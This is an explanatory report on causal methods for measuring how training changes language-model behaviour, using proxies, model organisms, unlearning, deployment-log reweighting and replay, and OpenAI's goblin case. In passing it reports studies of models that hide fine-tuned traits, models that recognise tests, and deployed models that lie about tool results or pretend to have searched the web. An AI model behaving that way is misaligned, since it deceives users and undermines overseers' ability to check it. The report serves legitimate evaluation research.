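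There is good evidence that the effects of training data often carry over from small models to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) examined how changes in the training data affect models of different sizes. The effects on predictions were very similar in the large model and in proxies up to 175 times smaller, but proxies 370 times smaller tended to predict the large model's behaviour poorly. The study tested proxies for data attribution in vision models and dataset selection in language models, so the limit could be different for a trait such as hedging.

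König and colleagues describe forecasts of a model's average prediction error on ordinary text as the most successful. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. Forecasts of benchmark scores have had mixed results. Predictions also tend to become inaccurate when the pretraining data or other training settings change. An ability that appears only above a certain model size can't be studied in smaller models.

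Kocyigit and Yildirim's results show that an effect can grow or shrink with model size, depending on the training method. In mathematics, they subtracted the contaminated models' advantage on GSMPlus from their advantage on GSM8K to isolate the part that did not generalise. The difference grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank after GRPO. If a developer tested the smallest models with one method, the trend it found would be wrong for the other.

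A good fit among small models isn't enough to predict the effect in a large one. In an invented example, a developer trains pairs of models with 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters and finds that a hedging reward adds about 22, 18 and 14 points. Each threefold increase in size seems to reduce the effect by 4 points, so at 100 billion parameters it would be about 6 points. But the three results also fit a pattern in which the effect levels off at 14. Training a pair with 30 billion parameters would help to distinguish the two patterns, because the effect would be about 10 points if the decline continued and 14 if it had levelled off. König and colleagues argue more generally that experiments on proxies alone cannot establish whether results carry over to larger models, so someone has to test at a larger scale.

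### Adding the intervention to a finished model

Another shortcut is to add a different intervention to a finished model rather than remove the original one from its training. Researchers fine-tune the model to display a trait and study the difference. Safety researchers call the results "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans, and use them to test methods for finding hidden behaviours.

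Such models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary".

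Minder and colleagues gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to training examples that all share one subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases it also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

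In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more realistic intervention leaves weaker traces. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about 1 billion parameters, using seven training methods and three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The most realistic method modified part of OLMo 2's original DPO data and repeated the whole DPO stage. The other six further trained a finished model.

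The researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until the models trained to have the same trait showed it about equally often. They then looked for the trait with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle led to the correct trait 41.1 percent of the time on average across all the trained models, but only 10.8 percent of the time for models with the trait built into the original DPO stage. These models were also among the hardest to interpret with most of the other methods the researchers tried for reading a model's internals.

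Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help, contrary to the 2025 result. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons with the oracle, using equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data. Mixing made the trait substantially harder to find in two comparisons and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. They also retrained the baking models with three orderings of the training data, and the results varied much less between orderings than between training methods. This suggests that chance did not cause the main differences, although the baking trait was already hard to detect in most versions.

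Two models can therefore show a trait equally often and still differ internally. A developer can't learn how much a reward increased hedging by fine-tuning a finished model until it hedges in 30 percent of answers, because the developer chose that percentage. Using a fixed amount of fine-tuning would give a real estimate, but it would measure the effect of adding hedging at the end of training to a model that may already have learned to hedge.

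### Subtracting a small model's shift

A developer can also leave the large model as it is and try to calculate its untreated behaviour. The idea comes from a technique for the opposite problem, which is to predict how a large base model would behave if someone fine-tuned it. Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, proposed emulated fine-tuning, which borrows the change from a small model:

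log P(large, fine-tuned) ≈ log P(large, base) + [log P(small, fine-tuned) − log P(small, base)] + constant

P is the probability of a response, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term in square brackets is the change fine-tuning made to the small model. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) explains the formula using the best policy in penalised reinforcement learning, which multiplies each starting probability by a factor set by the reward and the penalty. The formula gets that factor from the small model's change and applies it to the large model.

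Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of an untreated model. This use is an illustration:

log P(large, untreated) ≈ log P(large, treated) − [log P(small, treated) − log P(small, untreated)] + constant

Suppose that a large treated model hedges in 90 percent of answers. The developer trains two small models, and the one with the hedging reward hedges in 60 percent of answers and the one without it in 20 percent. If we treat hedging as a choice between two responses, the calculation is:

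Hedge: 0.90 / (0.60 / 0.20) = 0.30

Don't hedge: 0.10 / (0.40 / 0.80) = 0.20

Untreated rate: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

This is the same as subtracting the small model's shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of hedging (the probability of hedging divided by the probability of not hedging). The reward raised the small model's odds from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of 6. Dividing the large model's odds of 9 by 6 gives estimated untreated odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. The large model's actual probability is 0.90, so the estimated effect of the reward is 30 percentage points.

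But the developer could just as easily subtract probabilities. The reward added 40 percentage points to the small model's hedging rate, so the large model would have hedged in 90 − 40 = 50 percent of answers without it. The reward also tripled the small model's hedging rate, which would put the untreated large model's rate at 30 percent. And it halved the small model's share of answers without hedging, which would put the untreated large model's hedging rate at 80 percent. All four calculations use the same three measurements, and those measurements can't show which is right.

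The difference between log-odds and probabilities depends on the large model's rate:

| Hedging in the large treated model | Untreated rate, subtracting log-odds | Untreated rate, subtracting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

Subtracting probabilities can give an impossible negative rate, which is a reason to prefer log-odds but doesn't prove they are correct. Log-odds follow from the theory only if the same reward and penalty apply at both sizes and both models reach the best policy. Supervised fine-tuning has no such guarantee. If hedging training pushed every model to about 90 percent wherever it started, we couldn't infer the large model's untreated rate from its treated rate, and every row would be wrong.

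The developer could choose between the scales by training two medium-sized models, one treated and one untreated, then using each scale to predict the untreated model's hedging rate from the treated model's and checking which prediction is closer. This test would be uninformative if the treated model hedged in 60 to 80 percent of answers, because the two predictions in the table are almost the same in that range. At 95 percent, they differ more, at 0.76 and 0.55.

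The estimate also depends on an assumption about the strength of the shift. *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) describes versions of the technique that multiply the small model's shift by a number fixed in advance. The untreated rate would be 0.79 if the reward moved the large model's log-odds half as far as the small model's, and 0.38 if it moved them one and a half times as far. Mitchell and colleagues report that scaling up fine-tuning improves adherence to the task, while scaling up pretraining improves factual knowledge. A small model's shift may therefore understate how much fine-tuning changed a large model's task adherence, in which case subtracting it would leave part of the effect in place.

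Noise in the small models also affects the estimate for the large one. If another seed had given an untreated small model that hedged in 15 or 25 percent of answers instead of 20, the log-odds estimate would have been 0.51 or 0.67. The calculation can't restore responses that the treated model never gives, because a probability of zero remains zero after division. If the treated large model hedged in every answer, the formula would return an untreated rate of 100 percent.

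### Subtracting a change in parameters

Task arithmetic applies a similar subtraction to a model's parameters. Researchers subtract the parameters before fine-tuning from those after it, which gives a vector they can add to a model to strengthen the fine-tuned behaviour or subtract to weaken it. Unlike emulated fine-tuning, this requires models with the same architecture and size, because a small model's parameters don't correspond one to one with a large model's.

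If the developer had the large model from just before the intervention, it could calculate the vector directly, but then subtracting it would only return that earlier model. Otherwise, it has to create a substitute by giving the finished model more of the same training:

rebuilt parameters = finished parameters − λ × (parameters after extra training − finished parameters)

Here λ is the number of times to subtract the change made by the extra training. Suppose a model has one parameter, which the original hedging training moved from 2 to 5 and the extra training moves from 5 to 6. Getting from 5 back to 2 means subtracting the change three times, so the right value of λ is 3. If the parameter had started at 4, the right value would be 1. The developer knows only the 5 and the 6, so they can't tell which value is right. The same problem arises when extending a dose-response line back to zero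 if every unit received a large dose.

A real model has billions of parameters, and the extra training may not move them in the same direction as the original training. Later stages may also have built on what the intervention changed. Subtracting a vector could then damage abilities that the untreated model would have had. A low hedging rate after the subtraction is not enough to show that the calculation worked, since a damaged model might also hedge less.

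### Unlearning and the retrained standard

Unlearning methods change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Their success has a clear standard, a model retrained without that data. The most direct way to measure agreement between the two models is to compare their responses to the same prompts.

The comparison should cover more than the average rate of the target behaviour. These invented figures give hedging rates by topic, with equal numbers of prompts in each:

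| Topic | Finished model | Retrained without the data | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Law | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Cookery | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 10% | 10% |

The unlearned model matches the retrained one exactly on average hedging, but it is off by 15, 5 and 20 points on the individual topics, an average absolute error of about 13 points. A developer who relied on it would therefore misjudge hedging about medicine.

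The developer also needs to know how much error to expect from chance. If two models retrained with different seeds differ by an average of 3 points per topic, an error of 3 points would mean that unlearning worked about as well as retraining, while an error of 13 points would be a clear failure.

An unlearned model and a retrained one could match at first but diverge after both receive more training, as Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated and clean models did. A stricter test would therefore give both models the same further training and compare them again. This matters most when the intervention came early, since the untreated model would have had to go through all the later stages.

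Researchers often test unlearning on data that they added by repeated fine-tuning. König and colleagues point out that this differs from a single pass in pretraining. The retrained model used as the standard for comparison then takes little compute to produce, because it only has to omit that fine-tuning. However, an unlearning method may match a retrained model less closely when the data came from pretraining.

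The comparison is most useful on smaller models, which a developer can afford to retrain to measure the method's error before using it on a model that will be trained only once.

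## When can deployment logs identify the effect of training?

A deployment log is a record of an assistant in use. It typically contains each request and response, the earlier turns of the conversation, the time, the model version and the settings, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It may also contain tool calls, the probability of each token in the response, and users' reactions, such as ratings or requests for another answer.

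A log of treated models alone can't show what the training changed, however long it is. A log becomes useful for this if some of its responses come from an untreated model, or if the developer can still run an untreated model on the logged requests. The results then apply to the part of the traffic that the log covers. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, but excluded enterprise customers, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

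### Ways to compare two models in use

Deployment logs reveal the most about the effect of training when the developer randomly assigns users to models. In a holdback, the developer keeps an untreated version of the model and gives it to a random 1 percent of users. The two groups would have behaved alike, on average, with the same model, so any difference between them is an effect of the model they received. This includes differences that take weeks to appear, such as whether users come back.

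The size of the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. Bonvini and colleagues give a lower bound on the variance of any standard estimate of an average effect, and one term in that bound is the variance of the untreated outcome divided by the probability of being untreated. With a million users, a 1 percent holdback contains 10,000 people. If 5 percent of them complain about an answer, the standard error of that rate is about 0.2 percentage points. The comparison can also go wrong if users switch versions or read answers that coworkers got from the other version. It involves only one trained model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the effect would vary between training runs.

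In a staged release, some groups of users keep the old model while others get the new one. Suppose subscribers switch in March and free users in April. The developer can apply difference-in-differences, using free users as the controls for March. The parallel trends assumption would fail if subscribers began asking more tax questions that month. Randomizing the order in which groups switch would remove this systematic bias, but the comparison still ends when the last group switches.

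If everyone switches to a new model at once, the developer can only compare the periods before and after. The difference includes the effects of everything else that changed around that date. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across successive versions of GPT-5. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one version's deployment than between adjacent versions. The change between versions was larger only for the most variable categories. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these deployments, so some of the variation within a deployment may come from new instructions to an unchanged model.

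Comparing users who chose different versions or settings is usually the weakest design. Suppose users can still choose an untreated model, which hedges in 8 percent of answers, while the treated model hedges in 30 percent. If mostly programmers choose the untreated model, part of the gap could arise because their questions have more definite answers. The developer can compare answers within each topic, but it can't adjust for users' reasons for choosing a model if it never recorded them. Some customers may also have contracts that fix the version. For such cases, Bonvini and colleagues describe an estimand in which the treatment changes only for units that could plausibly receive either version. If the setting is only an instruction to be brief or cautious, both groups use the same trained model, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training.

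Replay avoids differences between users by sending the same logged requests to both models. The developer must be able to run the untreated model but doesn't have to offer it to anyone.

| Design | What it identifies | Main source of bias | Does it need an untreated model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Effect on whole conversations and on users | Users switch versions or influence each other | Yes, in use alongside the treated one |
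| Replay | Effect on the next response to the same conversation | The logged model shaped the conversation, and the test environment differs from the product | Yes, but not in use |
| Staged release | Effect on groups that switch while others wait | Groups have different trends | Yes, in use until the last group switches |
| Before and after | Total change around one date | Anything else that changed | Yes, at least in older logs |
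| Users' own choices | Difference between people who chose each model | The two groups ask for different things | Yes, as an option for users |

The ranking assumes that the two models differ only in the intervention. Successive versions usually differ in other ways too, so even random assignment between them would measure the combined effect of all the changes. To isolate the effect of a hedging reward, the developer would have to train a version without it and use that version in the holdback.

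### Reweighting a treated model's log

Off-policy evaluation was designed for situations in which nobody has put the model of interest into use. In this literature, a policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability, so a language model with fixed settings is a policy. The method estimates the untreated model's average outcome from the treated model's log:

untreated average = average over the log of [p0(y|x) / p1(y|x)] × r

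Here x is the request, y is the response, and r is the outcome, such as a user's rating. The treated model gives y in response to x with probability p1, and the untreated model would give it with probability p0. The weight p0/p1 counts a response more heavily if the untreated model would have given it more often than the treated model does. Each response appears in the log with probability p1, so its expected contribution to the weighted average is p1 × (p0/p1) × r = p0 × r, the same as it would be under the untreated model.

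In this invented example, answers are either hedged or plain:

| Answer | Treated model | Untreated model | Weight | Users who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Plain | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 | 70% |

Users approve of 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 54 percent of the treated model's answers. For the untreated model, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 3 × 0.70 = 62 percent, so the training lowered approval by 8 points. The calculation assumes that a user would rate the same answer the same way whichever model wrote it.

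The first obstacle is that p0 is unknown. To compute it, the developer must run the untreated model over every logged response and record the probability it assigns to each. This requires access to the untreated model, and a developer with that access could generate new responses instead. Reweighting is therefore most useful when responses are easy to generate but outcomes, such as ratings from real users, are hard to collect.

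A developer might use the base model in place of the missing one, but its probabilities may be too different from the deployed model's. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) shows how much such a mismatch can reduce the information in a log. When the records of 500 patients were weighted to shift them from the doctors' decisions towards those of a base language model, the effective sample size was only 2.1, mainly because one patient carried about 63 percent of the total weight.

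### Why long responses make the weights unstable

The weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the untreated model gives each token a probability 1.05 times as high as the treated model does, the weight for a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If each ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 0.00004.

Those figures assume that every token deviates in the same direction. In practice some ratios would be above 1 and others below, which helps, but only while they stay close to 1. If the ratios vary independently around an average of 1 with standard deviation s, then for a response of T tokens:

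effective share of the log = 1 / (1 + s²)^T

For 200 tokens, the share is 61 percent when s is 0.05, 14 percent when it is 0.10, and 0.04 percent when it is 0.20. In the last case, a million responses would be worth about as much as 400. The share also falls as responses get longer, reaching 8 percent at 1,000 tokens even when s is 0.05. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, likewise notes that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with response length. Analysts often cap the largest weights, but *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) points out that this gains stability by introducing bias.

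Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They used a log from Llama 3.3 70B to estimate the quality of an exact copy of that model, the same model with a different system prompt, a deliberately unhelpful version, and a larger Llama model. The effective sample size was below 1 percent of the log for every model except the copy. For the copy it was only 26 percent, although every weight should have been 1. They suspect that the probabilities were unreliable, for example because systems split the text into tokens differently.

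Reweighting put pairs of models in the correct order 38 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge model ordered 94 percent of pairs correctly. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model, not with human users.

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80 percent, but accuracy reached only 47 percent. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage. They define a typical region that contains 90 percent of the other model's responses, and only 19 to 49 percent of logged responses fell in it. But by their formula, this shortfall alone would make the standard error about 1.3 to 2.1 times as large. They report an increase of 24 to 61 times, so most of the increase apparently comes from a mismatch between the two models within the typical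 region.

Reweighting is more likely to work when the model chooses among few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to a coaching assistant's choice of tool and style at each turn, rather than to the full text. At most 0.29 percent of the weights reached the cap of 50. A developer could similarly reweight on whether an answer hedges, but would have to assume that hedged answers from the two models are otherwise equally good.

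Another approach replaces token probabilities with a measure of similarity. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) starts with a judge model's scores for new responses from the model of interest, then corrects them using human ratings of an older model's responses, giving more weight to the older responses closest in meaning to the new ones. This still requires responses from the model of interest, so it reduces the need for new human ratings but not for an untreated model.

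### Responses the treated model never gives

Reweighting can't recover the outcomes of responses that are absent from the log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) analyses cases where the policy that produced the log gives zero probability to responses that the policy being evaluated would give. The estimate then leaves those responses out, which is equivalent to scoring them as zero, and more logged data doesn't help.

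Suppose 20 percent of the untreated model's responses lie outside the logged support, the set of responses that the treated model gives with probability above zero. The outcome is a score between 0 and 1, and the supported responses contribute 0.30 to the untreated average. If m is the unknown average score of the unsupported responses:

untreated average = 0.30 + 0.20 × m

Since m lies between 0 and 1, the average lies between 0.30 and 0.50. If the treated model averages 0.45, the training could have done anything from lowering the score by 0.05 to raising it by 0.15. The same worst-case reasoning gives bounds for groups with no untreated models, but here the bounds are only 0.20 apart because the log covers the rest.

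The average weight can reveal missing support. It should be 1 with full support, but in this example it would be 0.80 because the log can represent only 80 percent of the untreated model's responses. Many analysts divide the estimate by the average weight to make it more stable. Here that gives 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, which is correct only if the unsupported responses have the same average score as the supported ones. With long responses, the average weight may be far below 1 by chance even with full support, because the log misses a few responses with very large weights.

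In principle, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. But many products sample only from the most likely tokens, and some always choose the single most likely one. Even without such limits, a response with a probability of one in a billion probably won't appear in a log of a million responses. The log may therefore contain no plain answers even if the treated model can produce them.

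Sachdeva and colleagues describe three remedies, which they developed for choosing a new policy. The first excludes unsupported responses, so the developer would be evaluating an untreated model restricted to responses that the treated model produces. The second predicts the missing outcomes. If a statistical model predicts an average of 0.60 for the unsupported responses, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.42, and its error depends on how accurate that prediction is. The third considers only policies that rarely produce unsupported responses. This works well for choosing among many policies, but a developer that wants to know about one particular untreated model can't substitute another.

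An analyst can also narrow the bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) limits how fast the average outcome can change between similar cases, then calculates the highest and lowest values consistent with the data. In the example, suppose every unsupported response closely resembles supported ones that average 0.40, and its average outcome differs from theirs by at most 0.10. The unsupported responses then average between 0.30 and 0.50, which puts the untreated average between 0.36 and 0.40. The treated model's average of 0.45 would be above that whole range. This conclusion depends on the 0.10 limit, which an analyst can't check for responses missing from the log.

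When a system always makes the same choice in the same situation, comparing almost identical situations where it chooses differently may still give some information. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses places where a small change in the situation switches the system's action. Like the comparison of strings just inside and outside a tokeniser's vocabulary, this gives an effect only near the boundary.

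Older logs can fill other gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers a system that chooses among actions 1, 2 and 3 in one period and 1, 2 and 4 in the next, so that only the combined log covers all four. Similarly, an earlier assistant may have given plain answers that the current one never gives. Combining their logs requires assuming that users would react to plain answers now as they did then. Older logs can't fill this gap if no earlier assistant gave plain answers either.

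### Replaying logged conversations

A developer that can run the untreated model doesn't need to reweight anything. Williams and colleagues used replay to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave. They took random user messages from conversations with the previous version, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about a tool's results.

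The researchers compared the replay forecasts with older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused problems before and existed only for harmful content. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older tests did so in 7.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The rates ranged from about one to more than 300 cases per 100,000 responses, so a forecast that repeated the previous version's rates would probably correlate strongly too. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average.

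The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Lying about tools rose from 65 cases per 100,000 responses to 207, close to the 198 that replay had predicted. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, replay predicted 1.7 cases and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they had improved their method after the release, so these weren't strictly advance predictions.

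To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and prompts were the same as in actual use, the remaining gap had to come from differences between the test environment and the product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Comparing a replay of the untreated model with the treated model's deployment log can misstate the effect of training, because the replay environment may itself change behaviour. Suppose the replay environment lacks a tool, and this halves the rate of some misbehaviour in every model. Per 100,000 responses, the treated model misbehaves 40 times in deployment and 20 times in replay, while the untreated model misbehaves 10 times in replay. Comparing the untreated replay with the log suggests that training quadrupled the rate, but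 comparing the two replays correctly shows that training doubled it. Comparing replays fails if the replay environment affects the two models differently, as it might if training had taught only the treated model to overuse the missing tool.

Agents that edit files or call outside services are harder to replay, because each result depends on the state of those files and services. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes feeding a new model the recorded tool outputs and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. But a call that the original model never made has no recorded output. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the missing outputs, with access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past calls. A GPT-5.4 judge shown one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for real 49.5 percent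 of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the additional information, the figure was 11.6 percent.

Models are less likely to recognise replay as a test than they are most written tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This matters to a developer studying a reward for good behaviour, because the reward may have changed the model's behaviour more in tests than in use.

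### Conversations shaped by the logged model

Replay holds the prompts fixed, but after the first turn a prompt contains the logged model's earlier answers and the user's replies to them. Suppose a treated model hedges when someone asks about a headache, the user presses for a direct answer, and the developer replays the conversation from that point with the untreated model. The untreated model might have answered directly the first time, and then the user would not have asked again. In the replay, it may also copy the cautious tone of the treated model's earlier answer.

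The full effect of deploying one model instead of the other has two parts:

total effect = (treated model − untreated model, both on the treated model's conversations) + (untreated model on the treated model's conversations − untreated model on its own)

Replaying the treated model's logged conversations with the untreated model measures how training changes responses within those conversations, but misses any effect training has by changing the conversations themselves. In a hypothetical case, the treated model hedges in 30 percent of responses in its own conversations. The untreated model hedges in 18 percent when it responds in those same conversations, and would hedge in 10 percent in its own. Replay gives an effect of 12 percentage points, but the total effect is 20.

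A result from Williams and colleagues suggests that changes in users' conversations can reverse the direction of a comparison between models. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 responses in use, but fell from 56 to 38 in replay. For the next release, they replayed GPT-5.2 again, apparently on its own conversations, and got 100. If so, GPT-5.2 was stricter than its predecessor on the older conversations, and the increase came from a change in the conversations. Users may have started asking for different things on their own, or GPT-5.2's earlier answers may have led them to do so. Only the second would be an effect of the model, and random assignment could distinguish the two.

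A developer can avoid the problem within a conversation by replaying only first messages. This leaves out behaviour that develops over many turns, and even first messages may reflect what users have learned to expect from the treated model. The alternative is to simulate the user for several turns. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from this in preliminary experiments, but their models were successive versions of one product. An assistant that skipped a whole training stage might lead users into much less familiar conversations.

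### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to logs, but they can replay public conversations. The best-known source is WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations can substitute for a private log. They had five OpenAI models write a new final response to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in actual use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to measure a modest change.

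Estimating the effect of training depends more on whether replay ranks models correctly. Within each category, the average rank correlation between WildChat and actual use was 0.57. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were much worse for behaviour involving tools or long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

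Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge the responses. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may just be measuring general quality, and GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Developers can also train models on public conversations such as those in WildChat, so some models may have been trained on the same conversations that researchers replay.

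Researchers can compare models without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts and had a third model describe how each pair of responses differed. They grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses and tested these on 500 new prompts. They found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Tables appeared in 0.7 percent of responses from the stable version and 13.9 percent from a later preview, while LaTeX math appeared in 5.2 percent and 11.1 percent, respectively. Outsiders don't know which changes in training caused these differences.

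Kempf and colleagues compared fine-tuned models, some of which they trained themselves, with the original models, so they could attribute the differences to the fine-tuning. Training a Qwen model on risky financial advice made it give harmful advice, as intended, but also shortened its average response from 496 tokens to 68. A developer that measured only harmful advice would have missed the change in length.

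The method failed on a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The assumption could visibly affect the responses to only a few WildChat prompts, and the responses never stated it. Researchers can choose prompts that would reveal such a trait, like requests for clothing advice, only if they already suspect it.

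## What have developers established from their own logs?

A developer can combine its logs with training records that outsiders never see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually detailed investigation of this kind, which examined why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

### Counting goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of verbal tics. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent and use of "gremlin" 52 percent.

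This before-and-after comparison shows that the words became more common but not why. Users may have started asking for more fantasy stories, for example. Wu, Li and colleagues argue in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) that a word count needs a baseline of text written for similar purposes and audiences. OpenAI could have created one by replaying the same requests with both versions, but the difference in word counts would still have reflected every change between them.

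The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This option added a system prompt that described the assistant as a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as high with the Nerdy prompt as without it. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly. The difference rules out a trend that affects all responses equally, but a model that had learned the habit from the web could still mention goblins more often when given a playful prompt.

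The 78-fold ratio also combines the effects of training, the prompt and users' choices. The prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI could remove the influence of users' choices by sending the model the same requests with and without the prompt, but that would measure only the prompt's effect.

Changes over time don't provide a clean comparison either. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 relative to GPT-5.2:

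| Personality | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Using Default as the control group would understate the effect of Nerdy training if that training also caused some of the rise in mentions with Default. Mentions rose about 40-fold with Nerdy and 1.6-fold with Default, so this comparison attributes a factor of about 24 to Nerdy training. OpenAI later found that the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt.

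### What the training records added

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that the model had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

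This is better evidence about training than the usage figures, because it holds the task fixed and doesn't depend on which users chose Nerdy. It also points to a specific reward that could have produced the habit. If that reward were unrelated to mentions of creatures, outputs containing them would score higher in only about half of the datasets. The 76.2 percent figure doesn't show how large the difference in scores was or how much it changed the model's behaviour.

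The responses that mentioned creatures may also have scored well because they were more playful in other ways. Reinforcement learning reinforces whole responses, so it would still have made the creatures more common. But if a developer had penalised only the word "goblin", the model might have mentioned trolls instead.

The audit explained why responses mentioned creatures with the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also did so without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often responses with and without the prompt mentioned creatures during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it concluded that the habit had probably transferred to responses without it.

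An invented example shows why this undermines the obvious comparison:

| Responses | Mentions before training | Mentions after training | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the Nerdy prompt | 0.78% | 7.80% | 7.02 | Tenfold |
| Without it | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.09 | Tenfold |

If the reward caused both rises, it multiplied mentions by ten both with and without the prompt. An analyst who used the responses without the prompt as controls would find almost the whole effect in percentage points (7.02 − 0.09 = 6.93) but no effect in relative terms. The ratio between the two rows is 78 both before and after training, so in this example it measures only the prompt's effect.

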